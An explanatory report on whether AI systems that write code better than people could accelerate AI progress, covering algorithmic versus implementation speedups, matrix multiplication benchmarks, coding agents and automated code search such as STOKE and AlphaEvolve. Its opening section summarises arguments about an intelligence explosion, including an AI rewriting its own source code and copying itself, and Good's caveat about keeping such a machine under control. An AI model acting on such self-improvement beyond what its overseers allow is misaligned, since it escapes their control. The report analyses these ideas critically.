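# Superhuman AI programmers, efficient code and the speed of AI progress

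## The argument and what "efficient code" can mean

Programmers can usually rewrite a working program to run faster or use less memory. They call this optimisation, and they often stop early because their time costs more than the computer's. According to one argument that starts from this fact, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write code better than any person would speed up AI progress. Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a person, would then arrive sooner.

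The argument has five premises.

1. Human-written software is far from the best possible. For most tasks there are programs that would do the same work with much less time or memory, and nobody has found them.
2. A programmer of superhuman skill could close much of that gap.
3. Intelligence may need little code, since the human genome, which carries the instructions for growing a brain, would fit in under a gigabyte.
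4. Better software makes AI more capable on the same chips.
5. More capable AI improves software further, so that each gain helps to produce the next.

If all five premises hold, AI progress could accelerate without any new chip factories. The argument is interesting largely because factories take years to build, while a new program can be installed on existing machines immediately. But "software" and "efficient" mean different things in different premises.

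### Who has argued it

The last premise is the oldest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument doesn't assume that existing code is wasteful. He starts with a machine already far more capable than people, and he leaves open whether the improvements would be to its circuits or its programs.

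Later writers added detail about the software. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) described a "computing overhang", in which the right algorithms for AI arrive late, after cheap computing power has accumulated, so the new AI could immediately run in great numbers. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) described how an AI might improve itself. With access to its own source code, it could look for parts that could run faster or use less memory. In the simplest case, it would find a published improvement to a method it already used and adopt it. If it improved its pattern recognition, it would find more inefficiencies, and fixing those would free processing time for finding still more. It could also try thousands of changes on thousands of copies of itself and delete the copies that came out worse.

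Sotala also took up the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an ability that a superhuman programmer might have and people lack. Software is invisible, and any diagram of a large program shows only a small part of it. Yudkowsky imagined a "codic cortex" that would perceive code roughly as the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue cup as blue under yellow or red light without having to work it out. A mind with a codic cortex would see just as effortlessly that two differently built programs compute the same series of numbers. Sotala says this is speculation, but it makes the second premise more specific: people may be poor at programming partly because they have no sense organ for code.

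Writers on the forum LessWrong, where much of the early debate took place, disagreed about how much an AI could gain this way. *Why AI may not foom*, a post from the early 2010s whose title uses the forum's slang for a sudden runaway, pointed to the record of compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into instructions a chip carries out. By one estimate the post cites, all the compiler research between about 1970 and 2001 made typical programs only 3.3 times faster if they worked mainly with whole numbers, and 8.1 times faster if they worked mainly with numbers that have a fractional part. Others on the forum replied that these figures compare the same old program under older and newer compilers. An AI could also change its algorithms, they argued, and in scientific simulation a modern program might run about a thousand times faster than an old one for the same problem.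 They agreed that the gains would run out eventually, but did not claim to know where.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) is the most developed recent version of the argument. Eth and Davidson assume a fixed amount of hardware and conclude that AI systems able to do all the work of AI research could plausibly improve software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. They base this on how fast AI software has improved and how much research effort that took. Their case doesn't depend on the comparison with the genome, so the third premise may support the argument but isn't necessary to it.

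### Algorithm and implementation

The quarrel over compilers depended on the distinction between an algorithm and an implementation, which matters throughout this report. An algorithm is the method by which a program solves a problem, and an implementation is the code that carries out that method on a machine. For example, a company might want to find duplicate entries in a list of customers. One algorithm compares every entry with every other. Another sorts the list, which puts duplicates next to each other, and then compares only neighbours. A programmer could implement either algorithm well or badly.

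For a list of 1,000 names, the first method takes about 500,000 comparisons and the second about 10,000, a ratio of about 50 to 1. For a million names, the counts are roughly 500 billion and 20 million, and the ratio is about 25,000 to 1. Polishing the first method's code might make it about ten times faster on both lists. Programmers call this a constant-factor gain, meaning that the speed-up stays roughly the same as the problem grows. Compilers deliver mostly constant-factor gains because they don't change the method the programmer chose.

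The largest speedups cited in this debate come from changes of algorithm. Sotala repeats an example from a 2010 report by the US President's council of science advisers, in which performance on a benchmark production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed the remaining factor of 43,000. This is a single benchmark, presumably picked because the gain was so striking, so it is little evidence of how much faster an ordinary program could become.

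Constant factors still matter a lot in AI because computing costs are large. Most of the calculation in a modern AI system happens in a few kernels, small routines that each do one heavy job on the chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Doubling a kernel's speed is worth nearly as much as doubling the number of chips.

### Short code and fast code

People who call a program efficient may mean that it has a small code size, which is the number of bytes needed to write it down, or that it uses little time, memory and energy when it runs. These two goals often conflict. For example, a program that works out an answer whenever it needs one can be shorter but slower than a program that looks up answers in a stored table.

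Checksums show how a program can use more memory to run faster. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, so that whoever receives the file can repeat the calculation and detect damage. The shortest way to compute the common kind known as CRC32 is to process the data one bit at a time, with eight small steps for every byte. Because a byte can take only 256 values, a programmer can work out the result of the eight steps for each value in advance and store the results in a table. In the standard library of the programming language Go (2011), the simple version uses a table of 1,024 bytes, and a faster version uses eight times as much, 8,192 bytes. According to the documentation of *crcxx*, a checksum library for the language Rust, its slowest method uses no table. Adding a table of 32 entries usually makes the work two to five times faster, and going from 32 entries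 to 256 usually gains no more than a further factor of two.

The computer game *.kkrieger* is at the other extreme, because its makers put small size ahead of almost everything else. A German group, .theprodukkt, finished it in 2004 for a competition that limited entries to 96 kilobytes, less than many single photographs. It is a three-dimensional shooting game with several weapons and kinds of enemy. Games of that type then filled one or more CDs or DVDs. According to Activision Blizzard's *A brief history of the world’s smallest first-person shooter*, the group saved space by storing instructions for generating images instead of the images themselves. To make a stone wall, the program starts with a very simple pattern and applies noise, blur and distortion in a set order. It makes monsters by bending cubes and cylinders, and it plays music from a list of notes. The group then cut redundant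 lines from the code and compressed the rest, which reduced the file from 120 kilobytes to 96.

The player's computer had to carry out every recipe when the game started, which made for a long wait, and the running game used about 300 megabytes of memory, some 3,000 times the size of the file. When the game was released, Cariad Ilmara wrote in *First Person Shooter*, a notice on the news site Slashdot, that players would need a fairly recent machine, with a processor of about 1.4 gigahertz and 512 megabytes of memory. So *.kkrieger* is impressively small, but it needs rather a lot of memory and processing power for ten minutes of slightly buggy play.

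The 96 kilobytes also exclude the fonts and other parts that the game borrows from Windows, and DirectX, the Microsoft graphics software it uses for tasks such as lighting. How short a program can be depends on what the machine already supplies. Theorists deal with this by fixing the programming language first. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a stated language. This measure does not count running time. A page or two of code could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end, but no computer on Earth would last long enough to finish working out the first move.

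### Efficiency in AI

A modern AI model consists mainly of parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce those errors. The developers then stop changing the parameters, and people run the model on new questions. Both training and running the model take compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training takes a huge amount of compute once per model, while running the model takes a small amount for each answer.

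AI software efficiency is how little compute a system needs, in training or in use, to reach a given level of ability. Code size hardly matters, because the program that trains a large model is tiny compared with the model's parameters. Running cost is more closely related, but it can fall without any change in AI software efficiency. Suppose a training run needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a program achieves only a share of their peak speed, called its utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation the run takes 29 days. If an engineer rewrites the kernels and raises utilisation to 60 per cent, the run takes 19 days. This cuts the running cost but leaves AI software efficiency unchanged, because the calculation is exactly the same. If a researcher instead finds a training method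 that reaches the same ability with half the FLOP, AI software efficiency rises, and the run takes about 14 and a half days at 40 per cent utilisation. The next team can use both improvements.

Efficiency can also improve separately in training and in use. Eth and Davidson cite a finding by the AI company OpenAI that the compute needed to run image-recognition systems at constant accuracy fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. They track the compute needed for training separately. Developers can also trade one for the other, for example by training a small model for longer, which uses more compute in training but less for each answer.

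These gains reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, but the argument depends on gains in ability. Eth and Davidson connect the two by noting that a team that can train the old model with half the compute can use the rest to train a larger model, and larger models tend to perform better and acquire new skills. Some models also give better answers when they can calculate for longer on each question, so making them more efficient to run can also increase ability. Other improvements don't come from efficiency. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting GPT-3.5 to hold informative conversations and giving it a convenient interface. That was plainly progress for its users, but it would be hard to measure in FLOP.

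### Which premise needs which efficiency

The argument claims that human-written software uses far more computation than it needs to, and that a superhuman programmer could greatly reduce the amount. The relevant evidence comes from people or machines that take real programs, make them faster and measure the difference. Examples of extreme compression are the wrong kind of evidence. *.kkrieger* shows that a game can be made very small, but the trade-offs its makers accepted to shrink it are a reason to doubt that short programs are also fast.

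The biological premise is only about code size. If the genome sets a rough limit on how long a program for intelligence has to be, such a program may be short enough for a person or an automatic search to find. We can't infer from this how much computation the program would need to run, or how much experience it would need before it could do anything useful.

In the claim that better software makes AI more capable on the same chips, "software" has a broader meaning than usual. Eth and Davidson use the word for nearly everything in AI other than the hardware, including training methods, the choice of data, and the tools and instructions that developers build around a finished model. An expert in fast code might have nothing to contribute to most of that. Some improvements in code are also irrelevant to AI, such as making a company's payroll program a thousand times faster. Only the code that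 trains and runs the models matters directly, and it may have much less room for improvement. If a program already runs its chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed, better utilisation can make the same calculation at most 2.5 times faster. Any further gain has to come from reducing the amount of calculation needed, which depends more on AI research than on programming skill.

The feedback premise also requires gains in AI software efficiency to make AI better at research faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. An AI system that makes its developers' training code 20 per cent faster has produced one gain, but a speed record on a single program cannot show whether its successor, made slightly more capable by that gain, could find the next 20 per cent as quickly.

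## How much speed human-written software leaves unused

The best-known evidence that programs run far slower than they could is a matrix multiplication demonstration in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020). The article, published in *Science*, argues that transistors can't get much smaller and that future speed will have to come from software, algorithms and chip design. The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) summarised the result in a talk on future processors. On an 18-core Intel machine, the final version of the program ran 63,000 times faster than a version in Python, through successive gains of about 50, 7, 20 and 9 times.

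Charles Leiserson and Tao Schardl, who co-wrote the article, also teach the example at MIT, using separate timings that show an overall speedup of about 53,000 times. The course timings cover every small step, and all the figures in the table below come from them, as given in Schardl (2023), *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, a program takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. The total is one entry of the answer, C:

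c<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>ik</sub> b<sub>kj</sub>

In the course example, each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. C has nearly 17 million entries, and computing them all takes about 137 billion floating-point operations. Xu (2024), in *Practical Matrix Multiplication and the Roofline Model*, calculates the machine's peak speed from its specification: 2.9 billion clock cycles a second, two chips with nine cores each, and 16 operations per core per cycle. That is roughly 840 billion operations a second, so at peak speed the multiplication would take about a sixth of a second.

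| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain over the row above | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Loops spread over all cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Work divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
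| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |
| Intel's own library | 0.41 | 1.0× | 40.1% |

(The slides print 1.4 as the gain from dividing the work into blocks, but the times they give make it 2.3.)

Python takes nearly six hours. A program called an interpreter reads each Python instruction and works out what to do with it, and repeats this for each of the 69 billion passes through the innermost loop. Java also starts with an interpreter, but a "just-in-time" compiler translates the parts that run often into the chip's own instructions. A C compiler translates the whole program before it runs.

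The next gain comes from swapping two lines, which changes the order of the loops. Gu explains why this matters in *Case Study*, a lecture based on the MIT one. A processor fetches memory in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for eight of these numbers, and keeps recent blocks in a cache, a small store close to the core. C stores a matrix row by row. The original inner loop runs down a column of B, so each step jumps 32 kilobytes ahead and uses only one of the eight numbers fetched. After the swap, the inner loop runs along rows and uses all eight. Switching on the compiler's optimiser takes one more command-line option.

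Up to this point, the program has used only one of the 18 cores. Spreading the loops over all of them gives almost exactly the expected 18-fold gain. The block version then cuts each matrix into quarters and keeps quartering the pieces until they fit in the cache, so that a core can finish with a piece before other data push it out. The last gains come from vector instructions, which multiply four numbers at once. The compiler can insert these if the programmer lets it use instructions that older chips lack, but writing them by hand made the program faster still.

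Every version does the same 137 billion operations, so the whole speedup comes from implementing the same basic method better. This constant factor is much larger than the single-digit figures for compilers that LessWrong writers debated. The headline number somewhat overstates the gain, though. The factor of 18 comes from using idle cores, which would have had other jobs in a busy data centre. Without it, the gain is about 3,000. Also, few people who needed to multiply large matrices would start from plain Python loops.

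### The library was already there

The last row of the table matters most for the argument about superhuman programmers. Intel's Math Kernel Library is a collection of routines that Intel's engineers have tuned for years and that a programmer can use with one line of code. Its speed was within about 5 per cent of the hand-written version's. FastCode (2024), in a later edition of the lecture, calls the hand-written code "competitive with" the library.

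Schardl found that even this understated the speed of Intel's library, because the first call to the library is slow and the course had timed only one call. On later calls the library took about 0.30 seconds and the hand-written code 0.39. On a newer machine with 48 cores, the library took 0.06 seconds and the hand-written code 0.12. Schardl then rewrote his innermost routine to keep a block of the answer in the processor's registers, the few storage slots inside each core. This cut his time to 0.052 seconds, slightly faster than Intel's library, though the library was faster again on 24 cores. So a specialist who had studied this one problem closely roughly matched a product that anyone can install.

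Python programmers can get most of the gain by using an existing library. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a LessWrong post, reports that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 130 to 140 seconds with plain Python loops and 0.04 seconds with NumPy, a widely used numerical library.

The argument's first premise was that much faster programs exist but nobody has found them. Programmers had already found them for matrix multiplication, where most of the gap is between careless code and well-known practice. The example is better evidence about the many programs that no specialist has ever worked on.

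### Why slow programs stay slow

Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the first lecture of the MIT course, asks his students what matters more than speed in software. They name deadlines and cost, and his slide adds a dozen more properties, among them correctness, clarity, portability and ease of testing. He compares speed to a currency that programmers spend to get these other properties. Someone who chooses Python over C, for example, accepts a slower program that takes less time to write and that a colleague can read.

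For decades, a slow program got faster when its owner bought a new computer, because clock speeds rose steadily until 2004, as MIT (2022) notes in a later version of the slides. The same slides quote the programmer Michael Jackson's two rules of optimisation, which are "Don't do it" and, for experts only, "Don't do it yet."

Speeding up a program often costs more than it saves. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour and a server $1 an hour. Making a one-hour nightly job ten times faster saves about $330 a year, which pays for a little over three hours of the programmer's time. If the program keeps 1,000 servers busy all year, the same speedup saves nearly $8 million. Large companies therefore employ people to speed up a few heavily used programs and leave the rest alone.

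Schardl's routine shows the drawbacks of writing for speed. The plain C version is three nested loops around one line of arithmetic. To write the fast one, he had to allocate the core's 32 vector registers, using 24 for a block of the answer, three for B and one for A. Anyone changing the program later would need to understand that allocation. The code is also less general, since the textbook version assumes for simplicity that the size of the matrix is a power of two, and a library has to accept any size. Nor does its speed carry over well to other machines. The hand-written code that matched Intel's library on its first call on the old machine took twice as long as the library on the new one.

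Even a specialist can't always predict what will make code faster. Schardl tried a routine that fetched data about half as often by rearranging numbers already in the registers. It ran about 20 per cent slower, because on that chip all the rearranging goes through a part of the core that also does arithmetic. He could learn this only by writing the routine and timing it, and then he had to throw it away.

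Somebody also has to check that the fast version still gives the right answers. This work is easy to forget and can take more effort than writing the code.

### If optimisation becomes cheap

Dan Luu, a programmer who has worked on processors and on the index of Microsoft's search engine Bing, thinks optimizing software now takes far less human time and money. He used to guess how much a possible improvement would gain, say 2 per cent, and how many days he would need to verify it, and then often drop the idea. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* (Luu, 2026), he says that coding agents, which are language models that write, run and test code in a loop, have often cut the human time by a factor between a thousand and a million. He estimates that the work costs around a thousandth of what it did when engineers did it at Bing.

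A week of the $100-an-hour programmer's time costs $4,000. If an agent can do the same work for $4, speeding up even the nightly job pays for itself in five days. At that price, programmers can also try ideas that will probably fail, which used to be hard to justify. They can use less general code too, because an agent can write it for one customer's data and rewrite it when the data change.

Luu's main example is a program he built to play the board game Azul. He believes it is the strongest in the world by a wide margin, and that it wins mostly because it is fast. Each doubling of speed added about 100 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The program searches on many processor cores at once, which makes bugs hard to catch because the cores finish in a different order each time. Luu would have needed days to a week to write a tool for replaying a game exactly, but the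 agent built one in a loop without him. However, the agent more than once chose the wrong way to divide up the search, until Luu spent half an hour reading about the subject.

Luu sees making software fast as a specialism, like designing a good user interface, that most businesses had no reason to pay for. He therefore never thought that programmers should be ashamed of slow code. He claims that decent speed no longer requires a specialist, but someone still has to notice mistakes. An agent told simply to optimise will, he says, often do things that are badly wrong.

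Luu's factors are impressions from a post that he meant to write in half an hour and describes as non-rigorous. They are also about the cost of looking for speedups, and a cheap attempt may still find little. When Luu used agents to optimise ripgrep, a text-search tool that is already very fast, his first results were gains of 2 to 7 per cent on realistic searches. The argument is strongest for programs that nobody has tuned, where an agent only has to apply what specialists already know.

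### Better algorithms and faster chips

Over the longer run, programs have also sped up because people found better algorithms. Chips were improving at the same time, and users saw only the combined effect. The mathematician Martin Grötschel's production-planning benchmark, described in the previous section, separates the two. Averaged over its 15 years, the gain from algorithms doubled about once a year and the gain from hardware every 18 months. The US President's science advisers concluded that in many areas algorithms had far outpaced processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, object that this conclusion rested on linear solvers, the family of programs behind that benchmark, and that one family can't represent all the others.

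Another way to separate the two is to run new programs on old machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this for the satisfiability problem (SAT) in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). A SAT solver is given a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and must either find values that make the formula true or show that none exist. The researchers ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

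Two decades of software progress helped about as much as two decades of hardware progress, perhaps slightly more. The old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 53 formulas. On the new machine, they solved 71 to 93, with an average of 80. The new solvers on the old machine solved 77 to 106, with an average of 94. These last two teams tied at 124 when counting every formula solved by at least one member. The new solvers on the new machine averaged 191.

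The experiment has biases in both directions. The old solvers benefited from modern compilers and operating systems, but researchers had widely used this set of formulas to tune solvers, which probably helped the newer ones. Fichte and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for other formulas or solvers.

The effects of software and hardware are hard to separate, even for individual solvers. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old machine and only 76 on the new one, so twenty years of faster chips barely helped it. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver competition, solved 195 formulas on the new machine but only 77 on the old one, the fewest of any new solver there. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware, so some of what looks like a better algorithm may be a better fit to current chips.

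They also ran a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written several generations of SAT algorithms in a uniform style without hardware tricks, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the algorithm. The dominant method in the early 1990s guesses a value for a variable, follows the consequences and backs up when it meets a contradiction. Its successor also works out which guesses caused the contradiction and records a rule against repeating them. With the same preliminary simplification of the formulas, Knuth's version of the older method solved 45 formulas on the new machine and his version of the newer method solved 104. On the old machine, they solved 4 and 31.

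A less careful experiment in chess gave a similar result. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) slowed down the modern program Stockfish and estimated that it would play at Kasparov's level on a 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. He estimated that better chess software was worth about a 100-fold increase in compute, or ten years of hardware progress. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he estimated that Stockfish would lose only about 400 of its 3,400 Elo points on a desktop processor from 1997.

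The test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which Hippke conceded in the comments was almost unheard of when the 486 was new. The 486's speed was "unused" in the sense that it could have run a champion-level program in 1994. But Stockfish's developers tested their changes on far faster machines, and a programmer at the time who had only a 486 might never have found those changes.

Sherry and Thompson surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. By that measure, just under half of the families had barely improved since their first algorithm. At the other extreme, 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because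 someone had replaced a method that was impractical for all but tiny problems. For example, the obvious way to find the best layout for a certain kind of search tree takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the tree, but two discoveries in 1971 reduced that number to little more than the size of the tree.

The comparison with hardware depends on how big the problem is:

| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family per year |
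|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

Over 20 years, an improvement of 6 per cent a year multiplies speed by about 3, and 28 per cent a year multiplies it by about 140. But these rates are averages, and actual progress was uneven. A typical algorithm family had one or two improvements after its first algorithm, sometimes decades apart, and the pace of discovery has fallen since the 1970s.

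These numbers measure gains that programmers have already had the chance to take, so they are an imperfect guide to how much speed is still unused. Sherry and Thompson offer several explanations for the algorithm families that never improved. For example, some may already have the best possible algorithm, and others may have had little attention. A superhuman programmer could help only where a better algorithm remains to be found. The survey also leaves out approximate methods, which give a good answer with no guarantee that it is the best. Training a neural network is approximate in this sense, so the survey provides little direct evidence about AI.

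### Where the gap is large and where it is small

Thousand-fold gains are quite easy to find in code that nobody has tuned. In *Python Revisited*, part of a programming course, the teacher takes a Python loop that only adds up numbers and makes it more than 8,000 times faster, though he says he isn't a professional optimiser. The LessWrong post on NumPy describes how its writer once rewrote a company's recommendation program in C and cut the response time from about a second to under a hundredth of a second.

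These figures are for the slow part of a program, but the whole program usually gains much less. If a loop takes half of the running time, making it 8,000 times faster only doubles the program's speed. To go further, the programmer has to keep finding the next slow part.

Competent code for a demanding job lies somewhere in between. On the 48-core machine, Schardl started with a program that already used every core and worked in cache-sized blocks. With the compiler's best vector instructions, it ran in 0.82 seconds. His hand-written routine was 16 times faster than that. A good programmer without a library to call, or without weeks to spare, could easily have stopped at 0.82 seconds.

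The libraries themselves have little room left to get faster. After its slow first call, Intel's library ran at about 55 per cent of peak speed on the old machine and 49 per cent on all 48 cores of the new one, so better utilisation could only about double its speed. Mathematicians have known for decades how to multiply matrices with fewer operations, but the algorithms that save the most in theory have such large constant factors that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation.

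## How automatic search finds faster programs

To speed up matrix multiplication, Schardl wrote a routine, timed it and threw it away if it was slower. A computer can repeat that cycle by itself. It proposes a new version of a program, checks that the answers are still right, times it, and keeps or discards it. Then it starts again, usually from a version it kept. Programmers have built such systems since the 1980s. The main change since then has been in how the systems propose new versions. Massalin's early system listed every possible program up to a certain length, while recent ones use a language model to suggest changes.

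### Trying every program

In 1987 Henry Massalin of Columbia University described a "superoptimiser", a program that looks for the shortest code for a given function. The "super" distinguishes it from an ordinary compiler's optimiser, which improves code but doesn't look for the actual optimum. The compiler researcher John Regehr admits that the word sounds like nonsense, since nothing can be better than optimal.

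The superoptimiser worked on assembly code, in which each line is one instruction to the processor. It tried short sequences of instructions, then longer ones, until it found one that gave the right answers on a set of test cases. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, repeats an example from Massalin's paper, which finds the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1). Most programmers would write this with comparisons. The shortest version has three instructions and no comparisons:

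- `cwd` sets a spare register to −1 if the number is negative and to 0 otherwise.
- `neg` reverses the number's sign and, as a side effect, sets a one-bit flag to 1 unless the number was zero.
- `adc` doubles the spare register and adds the flag.

A negative number gives −2 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, and a positive number gives 0 + 1 = 1.

When a search covers every possibility, its failures are informative too. Massalin's search found no clever trick for dividing by a constant, which Massalin took to confirm that division is inherently slow on the processors studied. But the number of programs to check grows exponentially with their length. *ASPLOS*, a newsgroup post about the paper (Torek, 1988), quotes Massalin's estimate that finding programs of 12 instructions took several hours on a 16-megahertz computer.

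Even that was possible only because Massalin limited the search to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction, as Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) point out in *Stochastic Superoptimization*. The 64-bit processors in ordinary PCs have nearly 400. The table shows how many programs there are of each length, and how long a computer would need to try them all at a billion a second.

| Instructions in the program | Programs, with 10 kinds of instruction | Programs, with 400 kinds | Time to try all those with 400 kinds |
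|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 64 million | 0.06 seconds |
| 6 | 1 million | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 47 days |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 1.7 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 500 trillion years |

These counts leave out the choice of registers and constants for each instruction, so the true numbers are far larger. A faster computer hardly helps, because with 400 kinds of instruction, a machine 400 times faster could search programs just one instruction longer in the same time.

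### Random edits

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken's system, STOKE, makes random edits to a single program instead of trying every possible program. About half of the edits change what an instruction works on, such as a register or a constant. The others change the kind of instruction, swap two instructions, or replace or delete one.

STOKE gives each version a cost, which is the sum of a penalty for wrong answers and an estimate of running time. If an edit lowers the cost, STOKE keeps it. If an edit raises the cost by an amount Δ, STOKE still keeps it with probability

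e<sup>−0.1Δ</sup>

so it accepts an increase of 10 about 37 per cent of the time and an increase of 50 less than 1 per cent of the time. A search that accepted only improvements would soon get stuck at a program that no single edit could improve, even if a much better program were a few edits away.

To calculate the penalty, STOKE runs the program on 32 test inputs and counts the wrong bits in its answers. This gives partial credit to nearly correct programs, which the search can build on. Passing 32 tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, so STOKE also uses a theorem prover, software that can establish whether two pieces of code always give the same results. The prover can do fewer than 100 checks a second, compared with nearly 500,000 test runs, so STOKE calls it only when a program passes every test. If the prover finds an input on which the new program gives a wrong answer, STOKE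 adds that input to the tests.

The best result was for Montgomery multiplication, a routine for arithmetic on very large numbers in the encryption library OpenSSL. A standard compiler at its highest setting split one large multiplication into four smaller ones, while STOKE's program did it with a single instruction. That program had 11 instructions in total and ran 1.6 times faster than the compiler's, and slightly faster than the version experts wrote by hand. Schkufza and colleagues believe STOKE's program is the fastest possible, although no method can find the best program in every case.

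STOKE found the new algorithm by starting from random instructions and searching only for programs that gave correct answers. Another phase then sped up whatever it found. Schkufza and colleagues added the separate first phase because small edits to the compiler's code led only to tidier versions of the same algorithm. To reach the new one that way, the search would have had to build it alongside the old code, scoring worse as it went, and then delete the old code at the end, which was very unlikely. Each phase ran for 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

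STOKE can't handle loops as a whole, which rules out most of the programs people care about. On a short program that doubles each number in a list, it could improve only the code inside the loop, and the result was slower than the compiler's version.

For larger programs, researchers have mostly started with human-written code and changed small parts of it. In "genetic improvement", a system deletes, inserts and swaps lines of source code and tests each result. William Langdon reports that a University College London project he worked on made a program of more than 50,000 lines run 70 times faster. A gain that large suggests the original program had a lot of room for improvement.

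### Assembly code as a game

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) replaced random edits with learned guesses. The researchers, at the AI company Google DeepMind, treated writing assembly code as a single-player game. Each move adds an instruction, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it is. Their system, AlphaDev, extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing board games. A neural network learns from earlier games which instructions look promising and guides the search.

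AlphaDev worked on routines that sort three, four or five items, which larger sorting programs call repeatedly. It sorted three items in 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version, and five items in 42, compared with 46. For four items it only matched the human version, at 28. Part of the saving came from removing redundant work. One step in the standard method finds the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. The later step therefore only needs to find the smaller of A and B, which saves one instruction.

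The shortest program wasn't always the fastest. For a routine that sorts up to four items, AlphaDev found a version with 37 instructions, against 66 in the human version. But such routines contain branches, where the program chooses between paths, so the number of instructions doesn't predict running time well. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore ran a separate search that timed programs on real machines. The programs it found were 4 to 6 per cent faster than the human versions, a much smaller gain than the reduction in length would suggest.

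AlphaDev's new routines for sorting three, four and five items went into a standard C++ library that several million people use. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2023) reports that the library became up to 70 per cent faster on short sequences but only about 1.7 per cent faster on sequences of more than 250,000 items. Much of the time spent sorting a long sequence presumably goes into steps that AlphaDev didn't change.

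### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) uses language models to propose the edits. A language model is trained on a great deal of code and can suggest changes that a programmer might consider, such as a different data layout or a known technique from another field. It can also rewrite hundreds of lines at once, whereas random edits on that scale would almost certainly fail.

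The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with some other good ones as inspiration.
2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and a passage to replace it with.
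4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with quick tests so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores.

The 2025 version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for most of the ideas and a more capable one for occasional better ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), about speeding up calculations on encrypted data, explains that the system's database balances performance against diversity in traits such as program length. If every program in the database resembled the current best, the search could get stuck much as STOKE did.

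When a search makes better proposals, it needs fewer of them and can spend more computing on testing each one. STOKE tested tens of thousands of random edits a second. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals in total, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing on judging a single one. Novikov and colleagues also tested whether the models alone could explain the results. When they kept giving the models the original program instead of the best ones so far, the results were clearly worse for the same amount of computing. Results were also worse when they used only a small model.

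The engineering results are mostly improvements to code that specialists had already tuned:

| Task | Gain | How the team guarded against errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | The code only ranked machines already known to be suitable |
| Choosing block sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel | Kernel 23% faster on average; Gemini training time down 1% | The arithmetic stayed the same |
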